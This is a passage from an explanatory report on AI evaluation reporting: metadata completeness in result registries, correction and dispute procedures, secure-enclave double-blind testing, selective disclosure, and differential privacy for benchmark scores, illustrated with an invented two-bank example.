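| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy | Pass rate |

The path shows that the GPT-5 score covers one part of one benchmark in the MATH family. A reader who saw only "MATH" might compare the score with another model's score on easier problems or on a different set. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* still formally defines a result as a triple, (m, b, μ), where m is the model, μ is the metric, and b is now the whole path from family to split.

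Warnings also become more precise. If a contributor gave the temperature for the English tasks but not for the Spanish ones, a warning could apply to the Spanish score alone.

The path describes what someone measured, but not how they ran the test. Llama-2-7B's two perplexities would have different paths because they use different metrics. But LLaMA 65B's two scores could have the same path through MMLU to accuracy, and readers would need the harness field to understand why they differ.

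### How much organisations report now

Few public results come with this much detail. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 results, each a distinct combination of model, path and metric, for a minimal set of fields. The set was the temperature and the maximum output length, plus the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits for agent results. At least one field was missing from 48,698 results, or 96.5%. No agent result included the evaluation plan or the limits.

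This test was lenient because it did not require a record of the hardware or the random seed, a number that lets someone repeat the same random choices. Some of the remaining 3.5% may therefore also be impossible to reproduce exactly.

Developers' own reports were the least complete. The study compared 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and a third party. On average, the developers' reports filled 0.0% of the basic fields and the third parties' reports filled 16.6%. Both sides covered the same models and benchmarks, so the gap isn't simply a result of developers choosing different tests. Part of it could still come from details that were never copied into the record. For example, a developer may have stated a temperature in a technical report that nobody transferred.

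Batzner and colleagues calculated the low figure for temperature in Every Eval Ever, 23%, by averaging across reporting formats with equal weight. Weighting every row equally can give a very different figure. For the hosting service, the average across formats was 27%, but 98% of all rows omitted the service or marked it as unknown. The research-paper site alphaXiv supplied 71% of the results, so its gaps largely determine the figure for all rows.

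More recently, 78% of the 134,652 results in the live version of Evaluation Cards left out at least one detail of the set-up, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. The site's figure covers only the details that apply to each result, and its collection has grown, so the fall from 96.5% to 78% is not good evidence that reporting has improved.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied a much smaller sample in more depth. One person read twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, and their public code repositories. This reader scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to five topics: the benchmark's identity, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on static benchmarks, such as MMLU, averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost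 of running the models or a digest for the container image.

The scoring was somewhat inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper got half marks for settings because it did not name the inference engine for an open model, but the AgentBench paper left out the same detail and got full marks. For cost, a static benchmark's paper got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper reported training time and got no marks.

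These inconsistencies don't explain the whole difference between the groups. Leaving out the scaffold topic, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the topic pulls the average down. With cost left out as well, the static papers still lead by 0.71 to 0.48. The sample is too small to represent the field, and it covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Later papers that report agents' scores on those benchmarks may describe their scaffolds better.

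### Whether to accept incomplete records

A registry could refuse records with missing fields. If it had applied Reuel and colleagues' minimal test to their collection of 50,461 results, it would have kept 1,763, none of them agent results. It would also have excluded much of the evidence that reporting is poor.

Every Eval Ever therefore accepts partial records. If someone submitted a third MMLU score for LLaMA 65B without naming the harness, the software would issue a warning and store the record with the missing field marked. Readers who need to know the harness could then filter out that record. The schema's field list describes the harness as compulsory, so the software appears to enforce the rule less strictly than the schema states it. Evaluation Cards is similarly permissive and shows readers what is missing without giving a pass or fail.

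This approach gives contributors little reason to report more fully. Visible gaps may embarrass some developers into filling them, but the present figures don't show whether this happens.

*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, the software for EU regulatory sandboxes, has stricter rules. Its developers fully integrate a testing tool only after someone has shown how the tool's output fits the shared format. The documentation must give each metric's type, range, unit and, where relevant, formula. The software also records which tests the participants selected, so that a regulator can see what they left out. Ten tools had met the requirements when the paper appeared. Such rules are practical for a supervised test with a few participants, but they would exclude most of the public results that Every Eval Ever collects.

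Keeping a complete record takes much less work if software captures the details during the test. To do this in two open-source agent tools, Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines that save a record at the end of each run. They found omissions in the twelve papers but no false statements, and argue that automatic recording would help more than stricter peer review. A complete record can still be misleading, and their checking program can miss errors. It would accept a temperature of 999, for example, because it tests only whether required fields are present and have the right type.

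It makes sense for a registry to accept old public results with missing details and mark the gaps, since those details may be impossible to recover. In a new private exchange, however, the recipient can insist on a complete record. Bank A has all the necessary details when it runs the test, so Bank B can refuse to rely on the result until it receives them.

### Corrections, retractions and disputes

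Someone may discover a mistake after others have used a record. Every Eval Ever keeps the original result, because overwriting it would change the evidence behind earlier analyses without warning. Operators can add notes to the record, and they follow a different procedure for each kind of problem:

- **Correction:** For a small error, such as a mistyped model version, the contributor submits a new record. The old and new records each carry a link to the other.
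- **Retraction:** If a record rests on faulty data or someone submitted it by mistake, the operators mark it as retracted and give a reason. It stays in the collection so that others can still reproduce analyses that used it.
- **Dispute:** If people disagree about a record and its metadata cannot settle the matter, the operators can mark it as disputed.

Batzner and colleagues illustrate this system with a hypothetical dispute, because no real one had occurred when they described it. A contributor copies an agent's score from a public leaderboard. The agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated harness and that the current version gives lower scores. Another contributor wants to keep the score because the leaderboard reported it at the time.

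Both sides agree on the facts in the record, so more metadata would not help. The operators keep the original record, mark it as disputed and link to the discussion, without ruling on which score is correct. They invite the developers to submit a new record from the current harness, and they document the decision.

This procedure preserves the evidence but leaves the recipient to decide which score to use. A company that plans to use the current harness would probably prefer the new score, while someone studying the leaderboard's history would need the old one. The recipient could also miss the dispute, because the flag goes into the free-form field for additional details and some programs may read only the standard fields.

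A recipient that downloaded a record before its retraction won't see the notice unless it checks again, so it should keep the record's identifier and look the record up before each important decision. The EvalEval Coalition dates each version of the Evaluation Cards collection and asks readers to cite the version they used. Anyone who finds a wrong or missing number can report it with a source, according to the Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards*.

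These rules work only if the operators follow them. As a technical safeguard, the sandbox software keeps a log for some of its components and combines the hashes of all the log's entries into a single root hash. If the operator publishes the root hash, anyone who has it can detect a later change to an entry. The developers had not tested the complete log in their pilot. Others could use such a log to detect a change to Bank A's result after its submission, but not to check whether the result was correct when Bank A submitted it.

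## Testing without revealing the data, the questions or the model

Bank A's record leaves out the customer messages, so Bank B cannot repeat the test. Most organisations in a shared test have something similar to hide from the others. Several methods let them run the test together anyway, but each leaves something exposed.

### What needs protection

Revealing test data would often do the most harm to the people it describes. A hospital tests a diagnostic model on its patients' scans, and Bank A's messages may contain customers' names and account details.

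Evaluators need to keep their questions out of developers' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found strong evidence of leaked test questions for about half of the 31 models it covered. It also cites evidence that leaked questions inflate the scores of larger models more than those of smaller models.

Developers want to protect the model's weights, which are expensive to produce and could be used to cause harm. Any organisation may also want to hide its system's known weaknesses. For example, a fraudster could use a list of requests that Bank A's agent handles badly.

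The identity of the organisation and its suppliers can be sensitive too. A competitor would learn a good deal about Bank A's plans from its record, which lists its model, hosting route and tools. Removing the bank's name might not hide its identity if only one bank uses that combination. Recipients also need to know whether the contributor had an interest in a high score. A registry operator could deal with both problems by checking who the contributor is and publishing only a description, such as "a bank that built the agent it tested".

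The table compares the main methods. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Selective disclosure means leaving particular details out of a report.

| Method | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sends questions to the developer's service | The weights | The questions and any personal data in them, to the developer |
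| The same, with a contract and a promise not to log the questions | The weights, and the questions if the developer keeps its promise | The questions, if the developer breaks its promise or makes a mistake |
| The developer gives the evaluator the weights | The questions and personal data | The weights, to the evaluator |
| Federated evaluation on the data owner's machines | Personal data and test cases | The model, to the data owner |
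| A trusted host runs the test | Each side's material, from the other side | The data and the model, to the host |
| Secure enclave | Personal data, questions and weights | Whatever the approved program releases, and possibly everything if the hardware or software has a flaw |
| Selective disclosure | Hazardous questions, known weaknesses and identities | Whatever the report still contains |

Having a trusted host run the tests is the simplest way to keep two parties' secrets from each other. In July, the US standards agency NIST (2026) launched a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Data providers submit a dataset and a task, model providers submit a model, and NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participants have to trust NIST with their material,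 and a developer may not want to hand over its most valuable model weights.

### Sending the model to the data

MedPerf avoids a central host by sending the model to each hospital, which runs it locally and releases only the scores. According to Karargyris and colleagues, the committee that defines the benchmark also supplies two programs. One puts the hospital's patient records into a common format before the test, and the other compares the model's output with the reference answers afterwards.

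Running the test locally protects the patients' records but not the model. A test at 32 hospitals can put 32 copies of the model on machines that the developer doesn't control. The hospitals also take a risk by running someone else's code next to their patient data, and they have to make sure the code can't send anything out.

In August 2026 MLCommons and Google Cloud launched a version of MedPerf that runs in secure enclaves. According to Mitchell, neither the other participants nor Google can view the patient data or the model's code during the test. Before the system releases any patient data, it provides cryptographic proof that the approved program is running on the intended hardware. Researchers already use this version to test brain tumour models on private MRI scans from several countries.

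The new version runs on Google's computers, which have the powerful graphics processors that many medical models need. Patient data therefore has to leave the hospital in encrypted form. A hospital whose rules forbid this would still need the original version and a developer willing to send out its model.

### How an enclave shows what it is running

When a test runs on a rented computer, the computer's owner could read the data, or run a different program and return false results. An enclave reduces both risks with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the processor. The processor uses them to create a private key for signing statements, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

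The processor encrypts everything that an enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company's engineer who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data. The processor creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

Attestation is signed evidence of which program the enclave is running. It works as follows:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. This continues from the lowest-level code up to the application.
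2. The hardware signs a report that contains these hashes and a new public key for encrypted communication.
3. A participant checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the report includes a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The participant compares the hashes with those of the software it has approved.
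5. If they match, the participant sends its data through a connection secured with the new key. Only the software described in the report can read it.

The comparison in step 4 is useful only if the participant knows what the approved software does. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can compile it and check the hash. Otherwise, the hash shows that the software is some fixed program, but not which one.

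Two parties can use an enclave to compute something without showing each other their data. In the standard example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They both read a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances. The enclave returns the answer and deletes everything.

An AI test is harder to arrange because the code may be secret as well as the data. A developer's code for running the model can contain trade secrets, and so can an evaluator's code for analysing the answers. PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for joint work on private data, lets each side hide parts of its code. A companion tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The listed functions do basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and cannot send data out of the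 enclave. The other side can then approve the code without reading all of it.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

OpenMined first tried this with the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic in 2024. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's own model and tested it on five rows from a biology dataset. The model and dataset were both public, so the trial tested the software without putting anyone's secrets at risk.

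On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which two organisations had used unreleased prompts to test one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The two were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for independent audits of leading AI models. OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, founded AVERI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Until the pilot, outside testers had relied on contracts and no-logging promises to keep their prompts confidential, as Isaac, Messing and Lum note in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026).

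Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in a joint technical report, written mostly by people at Google or OpenMined. One party starts the enclave, pays for it and can switch it off, but has no other special powers. Both sides check the attestation, and they can exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark to make sure their code works together. They then upload the real material, with any secret code blacked out, and review what the other side has submitted. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved it, and sends the results to whichever party they have chosen.

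For the pilot, the enclave ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Google loaded the model's weights. AVERI supplied prompts from AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*. The prompts AVERI supplied came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff assess them.

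Singapore's institute then used its own private prompts to test whether the same model would produce content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

The technical report omits the number of prompts and the model's scores. It is therefore evidence that organisations can run such a test, but not evidence of how safe the model is. MLCommons also forbids anyone to publish AILuminate results other than its official ones. Participants who want to pool their results need to agree before the test on what they will release, because a confidential test can otherwise leave no record that others can use.

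The computing overhead was probably small. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, but they cite a 2023 NVIDIA article for this figure rather than reporting a measurement of their own. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. Larger models will add a technical problem because they need many processors, and the enclave would have to cover all of them and the connections between them.

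### How far AVERI still had to trust Google

An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In the pilot, the cloud company was also the model's developer, the party the evaluators most needed to keep from seeing their prompts.

Trask and colleagues disclose three weaknesses that increased this dependence. First, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code for running Gemini, or check all of it against the approved list, because the code included proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Second, outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system because the process uses private signing keys, although Google publishes the expected hashes and the source code, and outsiders have validated the build process. Third,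 Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The pilot therefore offered better protection against an accident than against deliberate deception. If someone had forgotten to switch off a log, AVERI's prompts would still have been unlikely to end up in a training set. But if Google had wanted to read the prompts, AVERI would have relied partly on Google's own code and services to stop it. Having an independent organisation verify the attestation would help, and so would running the test in another company's cloud, if Google were willing to put its weights there.

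Users must trust the chip manufacturer in any case. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, an attacker could forge an attestation. The processor's lowest-level code is also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it from source. But the code is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter it to spy on one of them. Users can also reject versions that are too old.

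In March 2026, OpenMined and the US government centre CAISI agreed to do joint research, which will use PySyft and its successors. CAISI wants to measure, for example, how AI affects workers' productivity, which may require sensitive data from real workplaces. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards and advice on measurement.

### What attestation cannot prove

Attestation shows that a particular program ran on genuine hardware. If the program also records hashes of the weights and questions it received, and the enclave signs those hashes together with the results, the recipient can tell that this program produced these results from these inputs. The recipient needs to know more than this before relying on the score.

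Attestation doesn't show whether the test was any good. If Bank A had run its 400 tasks in an enclave, Bank B could be confident that the agent passed 372 of them, but the 93% pass rate would still be little evidence of how well the agent would serve Bank B's Spanish-speaking customers. Attestation also doesn't cover work that people do outside the enclave, such as AVERI staff's assessment of Gemini's answers.

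Another question is whether customers get the model that the evaluator tested. AVERI could not see the weights, so it had to take Google's word that they were those of the public Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Attestation could help if the developer also used it for the public service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an existing Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved. If the test record identified the tested versions in the same way, customers could compare the two.

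An enclave also can't show that the questions were secret before the test. For the AILuminate prompts, the evidence is that MLCommons bound its suppliers to strict confidentiality and had kept the prompts in reserve. A recipient has to judge those precautions separately. Even when the test material stays hidden, the published scores can reveal something about the people whose data it contains.

The two banks would also face practical problems. In principle, Bank B could test its own agent on Bank A's messages without reading them. Bank A would load the messages into an enclave, Bank B would load its scaffold, and only Bank B would receive the score. However, Model M runs on its developer's service, so every message would have to leave the enclave to reach it. To prevent this, the developer would have to join the project and load the model's weights into the enclave. Bank B would also need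 simulated versions of its tools, because the real ones connect to outside systems. The test costs $8,000, so the legal work and code review could easily cost more than starting again.

### What evaluators choose to withhold

Evaluators still have to decide what to include in their reports. The international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include Singapore's, took up this question in July 2026. Its Canadian member published advice on what AISI calls "selective disclosure" alongside the network's first guidance.

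ISED recommends openness by default, except for datasets that contain dangerous information, methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may need correct answers to compare with the model's, and publishing those answers would spread the knowledge the test covers.

How much to withhold depends on the audience. The public should get enough information to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive details under suitable controls, and the developer may need a full account of the weaknesses to fix them. Evaluators can withhold a dangerous dataset and instead explain how they created and validated it, perhaps adding some harmless invented examples.

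The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also divides information into three levels: public, restricted to trusted experts, and private. But its default is the opposite, and information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not spread dangerous knowledge or draw attention to a danger. The defaults differ partly because the forum's brief deals only with biological risks, while the Canadian advice covers every kind of test. The forum also represents AI developers, who have commercial reasons not to disclose their models' weaknesses. To address the suspicion that they withhold results for those reasons, members could let an independent body read the full results and confirm that the public version is a fair summary.

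Governments also have to decide what to share with each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American AI safety institutes should share some categories of information with the other institutes in their international network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case.

The Canadian advice is to keep some test questions private and compare the model's scores on the private and published questions. If a model does much better on the published questions than on similar private ones, it may have trained on the published ones. Evaluators disagree about how many questions to keep private. ISED thinks the private share has to be large, because a developer can use a few published questions to generate many similar ones for training.

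Bank A could follow the same advice without an enclave. It could describe how it chose and sorted the 400 messages, and invent a few example messages in English and Spanish for each type of request. Bank B could then see whether the tasks resemble its own customers' requests, though it would still have to trust Bank A's report of 372 passes.

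## Publishing scores with differential privacy

Bank A can keep every customer message on its own computers and still reveal something about a customer through the scores it publishes. A score summarises many individual results, and a reader with two or more related scores can sometimes work out one of those results.

### How a score can reveal one record

Suppose Bank A publishes its result as 372 passes out of 400. A customer then asks the bank to stop using her message, so the bank removes it and publishes 371 out of 399. Anyone who knows about her request can subtract one result from the other and learn that the agent passed her task. Publishing only percentages would not prevent this, because the new score, to one decimal place, would be 93.0% if the agent had passed her task and 93.2% if it had failed.

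The reader learns little about the customer from a pass. But if Bank A also publishes scores by topic, and the number of tasks about overdue debts falls from 12 to 11, the reader learns that she wrote about a debt.

In a medical benchmark, a pass or a fail can reveal a patient's diagnosis. Someone who has the patient's scan and a copy of the model can run the model to see whether it detects a tumour. If they also learn that the benchmark marked this answer as wrong, they know the patient's recorded diagnosis.

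An attacker who can choose the answers learns more from each score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) describes such an attack on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Contestants submitted a probability for each test case, and the website reported their log-loss. For one case, the log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the contestant gave to the correct label.

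In a simplified version with two target cases, the attacker submits a probability of 0.5 for each of the other cases, which adds 0.693 per case to the total whatever the label is. For the two targets, the attacker submits probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 that the label is "yes".

| Label of first target | Label of second target | Log-loss from the two targets |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.115 |
| No | Yes | 2.313 |
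| Yes | No | 4.711 |
| No | No | 6.908 |

All four totals are different, so one reported score reveals both labels. The contestant repeated the attack on new cases and reached fourth place out of 848 in the contest's first stage without downloading any of the data. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) found a similar weakness in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. A contestant whose model was already accurate could infer a few labels with certainty.

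Scores for different groups of people can reveal who belongs to which group. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (2022) considers developers who are not allowed to see attributes such as race or gender, but can ask a compliance team how a model's results differ between groups. By asking about many versions of the model, the developers can reconstruct everyone's attributes. If the test set has n people and the smallest group has N members, with N much smaller than n, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to N log(n/N). For 10,000 people and a smallest group of 50, this expression is about 265, though the actual number of queries also depends on a constant factor.

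These attacks need many scores or very precise ones. A registry that publishes one rounded pass rate for each model reveals less with each score, but the information adds up. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest for AI reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. They acknowledged the risk that developers had begun to fit their systems to those tasks without seeing them.

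### What many statistics reveal together

A reader may be able to tell whether someone is in a dataset even if no two statistics differ by exactly one record. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed this with genetic data. The method uses positions in the genome where people commonly have one of two variants. It needs the person's DNA profile and the frequency of each variant in both the DNA mixture and a similar reference population.

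For each position, the method compares two distances:

D = |person − reference population| − |person − mixture|

For example, if a variant has a frequency of 100% in the person, 30% in the reference population and 31% in the mixture, D is 70 − 69, or 1 percentage point. The mixture is slightly closer to the person than the reference population is, which could easily be chance. Averaged across variants, D should be about zero if the person's DNA is not in the mixture and slightly above zero if it is.

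The test divides the average of D by its standard error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of positions. With 500,000 positions, an average equal to one-hundredth of D's standard deviation is about seven standard errors above zero. Homer and colleagues detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. They concluded that publishing only the variant frequencies from a genetic study does not hide who took part.

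Researchers now call this kind of attack membership inference. The attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the dataset. Being in the dataset can be sensitive information, for example if everyone in it has complained about a bank or has a particular disease. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) explains the theory behind a class of these attacks that are hard to prevent with small changes to the published figures.

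An attacker with similar data can do better. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (Oakley, Stites and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a model of how attributes depend on each other, such as how income depends on age and occupation. On five commonly used test models, it outperformed two standard attacks. The paper gives the example of someone who has the applicant records stolen from Columbia University in 2025 and could use them to attack other universities' admissions statistics. A rival bank with similar customers would have the same kind of advantage against Bank A.

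Attacks can also work when there are fewer published statistics than people. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) used counts from US census data to infer a sensitive attribute of one person at a time. The program first checks whether only one value is consistent with all the counts. If not, it estimates the most likely value. It had a true positive rate of 14% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker had to know the person's other attributes and have access to a similar dataset.

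This doesn't mean that a single overall pass rate puts customers at serious risk. Homer and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of frequencies, whereas a benchmark may have twenty published scores. The risk grows as the contributor adds breakdowns, tests more models on the same people's data and publishes more precise figures.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published figure can reveal about any one record. Organisations usually meet this limit by adding random noise to the figure before publishing it.

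Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, give the formal definition. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, and let D₁ and D₂ be any two datasets that differ only in one individual's data. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. In words, no published result may be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of a person's data as with another. The rule also applies with D₁ and D₂ swapped.

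An attacker might know every other record and think there is a 50% chance that a customer's message was about a debt. The next table shows how certain that attacker could become after one release.

| Epsilon | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Attacker's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn less. Near and Darais consider an epsilon of 1 or below a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most situations. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, but experiments have shown that values near the top of that range do not always protect people.

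Readers can still learn general facts from scores published with differential privacy. If the scores show that Bank A's agent does poorly in Spanish, a reader can infer that a Spanish-speaking customer probably got worse service, whether or not the test included that customer's message. Competitors can also see the weakness. To hide it, Bank A has to withhold the Spanish score or protect its whole contribution to a pooled figure, which takes far more noise.

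### The noise Bank A would need

The simplest method is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. The size of the noise depends on the figure's sensitivity, the largest change that one individual's data can make to it:

noise scale = sensitivity ÷ epsilon

The formula works because the Laplace distribution falls off at a steady exponential rate. If the true score moves by the full sensitivity, the probability density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity ÷ noise scale), which equals e^ε.

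Changing one of Bank A's 400 records could make the agent pass one more task or one fewer, so the overall score can change by at most 1/400, or 0.25 percentage points. At epsilon 1, the noise scale is also 0.25 points. The noise is smaller than 0.25 points about 63% of the time and smaller than 0.75 points 95% of the time, so Bank A's published score would usually be within 0.75 points of 93%.

The score already has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, because a different sample of 400 messages would have given a somewhat different result. Adding the noise raises the total standard error by only about 4%, so Bank A gets strong protection for each record with almost no loss of accuracy.

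The Spanish score is based on 40 tasks, so its noise scale is ten times as large, at 2.5 points. The sampling error is also larger, at 6.8 points, and the noise increases the total error by about an eighth. Bank B could still see that the agent probably does worse in Spanish.

If Bank A treats the number of tasks in each language as public, each record affects either the English score or the Spanish one, but not both. Bank A can therefore publish each score with an epsilon of 1, and the total epsilon for each record is still 1. It doesn't need to add separate noise to the overall score, because readers can calculate that from the two noisy scores, and further calculation on protected figures does not weaken the protection. The result would be slightly noisier than an overall score that Bank A protected directly.

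The noise protects nothing if the exact score is available elsewhere. Bank A's current record includes exact counts and a file with the outcome of every task, so anyone could calculate the true scores from it. The bank would have to remove both and base the confidence intervals on the noisy scores. It should also state the epsilon and the noise scale so that recipients can allow for the extra uncertainty.

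### Protecting a customer or a whole bank

The noise described so far protects only one record. A customer who wrote eight of the 400 messages could change the overall score by 2 points, so Bank A would need eight times as much noise to protect that customer at epsilon 1. With the original noise, the customer's epsilon would be 8, and the ratio in the definition could reach almost 3,000.

Near and Darais call this choice the unit of privacy and argue that in many ways it matters more than epsilon. They recommend protecting each person's complete data by default. An organisation can reduce the noise this requires by limiting how many records it uses from each person. Bank A could include at most one message per customer in the benchmark, so that protecting a message would also protect the customer.

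Suppose that 12 banks, including Bank A, want to publish the average score of their agents without revealing any bank's own score. Each score could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so one bank could change the average by 100/12, or 8.3 points. At epsilon 1, the noise scale would also be 8.3 points, and the published average could be 20 points too high or too low.

The banks can reduce the noise by clipping their scores to a narrower range. If they count any score below 80% as 80%, one bank can change the average by at most 20/12, or 1.7 points. But clipping also makes the average less accurate, because counting a bank's score of 65% as 80% would raise the average by 1.25 points. The banks also have to agree on the range before they see the scores, since a range based on the scores could reveal the lowest one.

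| What the noise protects at epsilon 1 (invented example) | Noise scale | Range of the noise 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One of 400 records, overall score | 0.25 points | ±0.75 points |
| One of 40 records, Spanish score | 2.5 points | ±7.5 points |
| A customer with eight of the 400 records | 2 points | ±6 points |
| One of 12 banks, scores from 0% to 100% | 8.3 points | ±25 points |
| One of 12 banks, scores clipped to 80–100% | 1.7 points | ±5 points |

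Hiding one member of a small group takes much more noise than hiding one record among hundreds. Even with clipping, the average would have to cover 80 banks to bring the noise scale down to the 0.25 points that Bank A needed for its records. With 12 banks, the published average could show that Bank A's agent is far below the norm, but not that the agent is two points above it.

### Repeated releases and the privacy budget

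Each new release from the same data reveals a little more about that data. Under the basic rule, the total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for each release. If Bank A tests 50 models on the same messages and publishes each score at epsilon 1, the total is 50, which makes the privacy guarantee practically meaningless.

If Bank A published the same score 50 times with new noise each time, a reader could average the 50 figures and reduce the noise to a standard deviation of about 0.05 points. The possible true scores are 0.25 points apart, so the reader could almost certainly work out the exact number of passes.

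To keep the total epsilon at 1, Bank A could give each of the 50 releases an epsilon of 0.02. The noise scale for its overall score would then rise from 0.25 to 12.5 points. Near and Darais describe variants of differential privacy in which the total epsilon grows more slowly over many releases, in exchange for a slightly weaker guarantee. Under one variant, the total for 50 releases at epsilon 0.1 would be about 3.6 instead of 5. But the same calculation gives no improvement for 50 releases at epsilon 1.

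Registry operators can manage this with a privacy budget, which is an upper limit on the total epsilon. They would need a ledger for each dataset, because the budget protects the people in the data and testing a new model does not reset it. Here is an invented ledger for Bank A's 400 messages, with a limit of 3.

| Request (invented) | Epsilon | Total |
|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish scores for Model M | 1 | 1 |
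| Overall score, calculated from those two | 0 | 1 |
| English and Spanish scores for a newer model | 1 | 2 |
| Another bank asks for Model M's scores again | 0 | 2 |
| Scores for Model M by type of request | 1 | 3 |
| Scores for a third model | Refused | 3 |

The repeated request uses none of the privacy budget because the operator sends the figures it has already published. The scores by type use 1 in total, provided that each message belongs to only one type.

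This limit of 3 is above the conservative value of 1, and Bank A used it up after testing two models. A company that tests a new model every month would soon have to collect messages from other customers or publish less. The ledger also has to include what Bank A publishes elsewhere, because if two registries each kept a separate budget of 3 for the same messages, the total could reach 6.

### How noise makes results harder to verify

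A recipient normally checks a score by recomputing it from the item-level results or by repeating the test. If the published score includes noise, neither method will reproduce it exactly. This is a minor problem for Bank A's overall score, because a difference of more than 0.75 points would still look suspicious. For the Spanish score, the recipient would have to accept differences of up to 7.5 points, and a contributor could hide a false result within that margin.

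*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes how a dishonest publisher can change a figure and blame the difference on noise. Publishing the noise would expose the lie, but it would also remove the privacy protection, so the publisher has a good excuse to keep the noise secret.

If Bank A adds its own noise, it can inflate its score without inventing a number, by drawing the noise repeatedly and publishing the most flattering result. With 20 draws, there is a 75% chance that at least one would raise the Spanish score by 5 points or more. With 100 draws, there is a 60% chance of a gain of at least 10 points, enough to raise the score from 75% to 85%. A computer can do this in well under a second, and the published figure would look like an ordinary noisy score.

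Redrawing the noise also weakens the privacy guarantee. If a bank always publishes the highest of 20 draws, the noise in the published score no longer follows a Laplace distribution, and in the worst case that score reveals as much as 20 separate releases would.

The simplest remedy is for Bank A to send its exact score to the registry operator, who would draw the noise once and publish the noisy score. This works if Bank A trusts the operator with the exact score and recipients trust the operator not to favour anyone. The operator could also let an auditor confidentially compare the exact score with the bank's logs.

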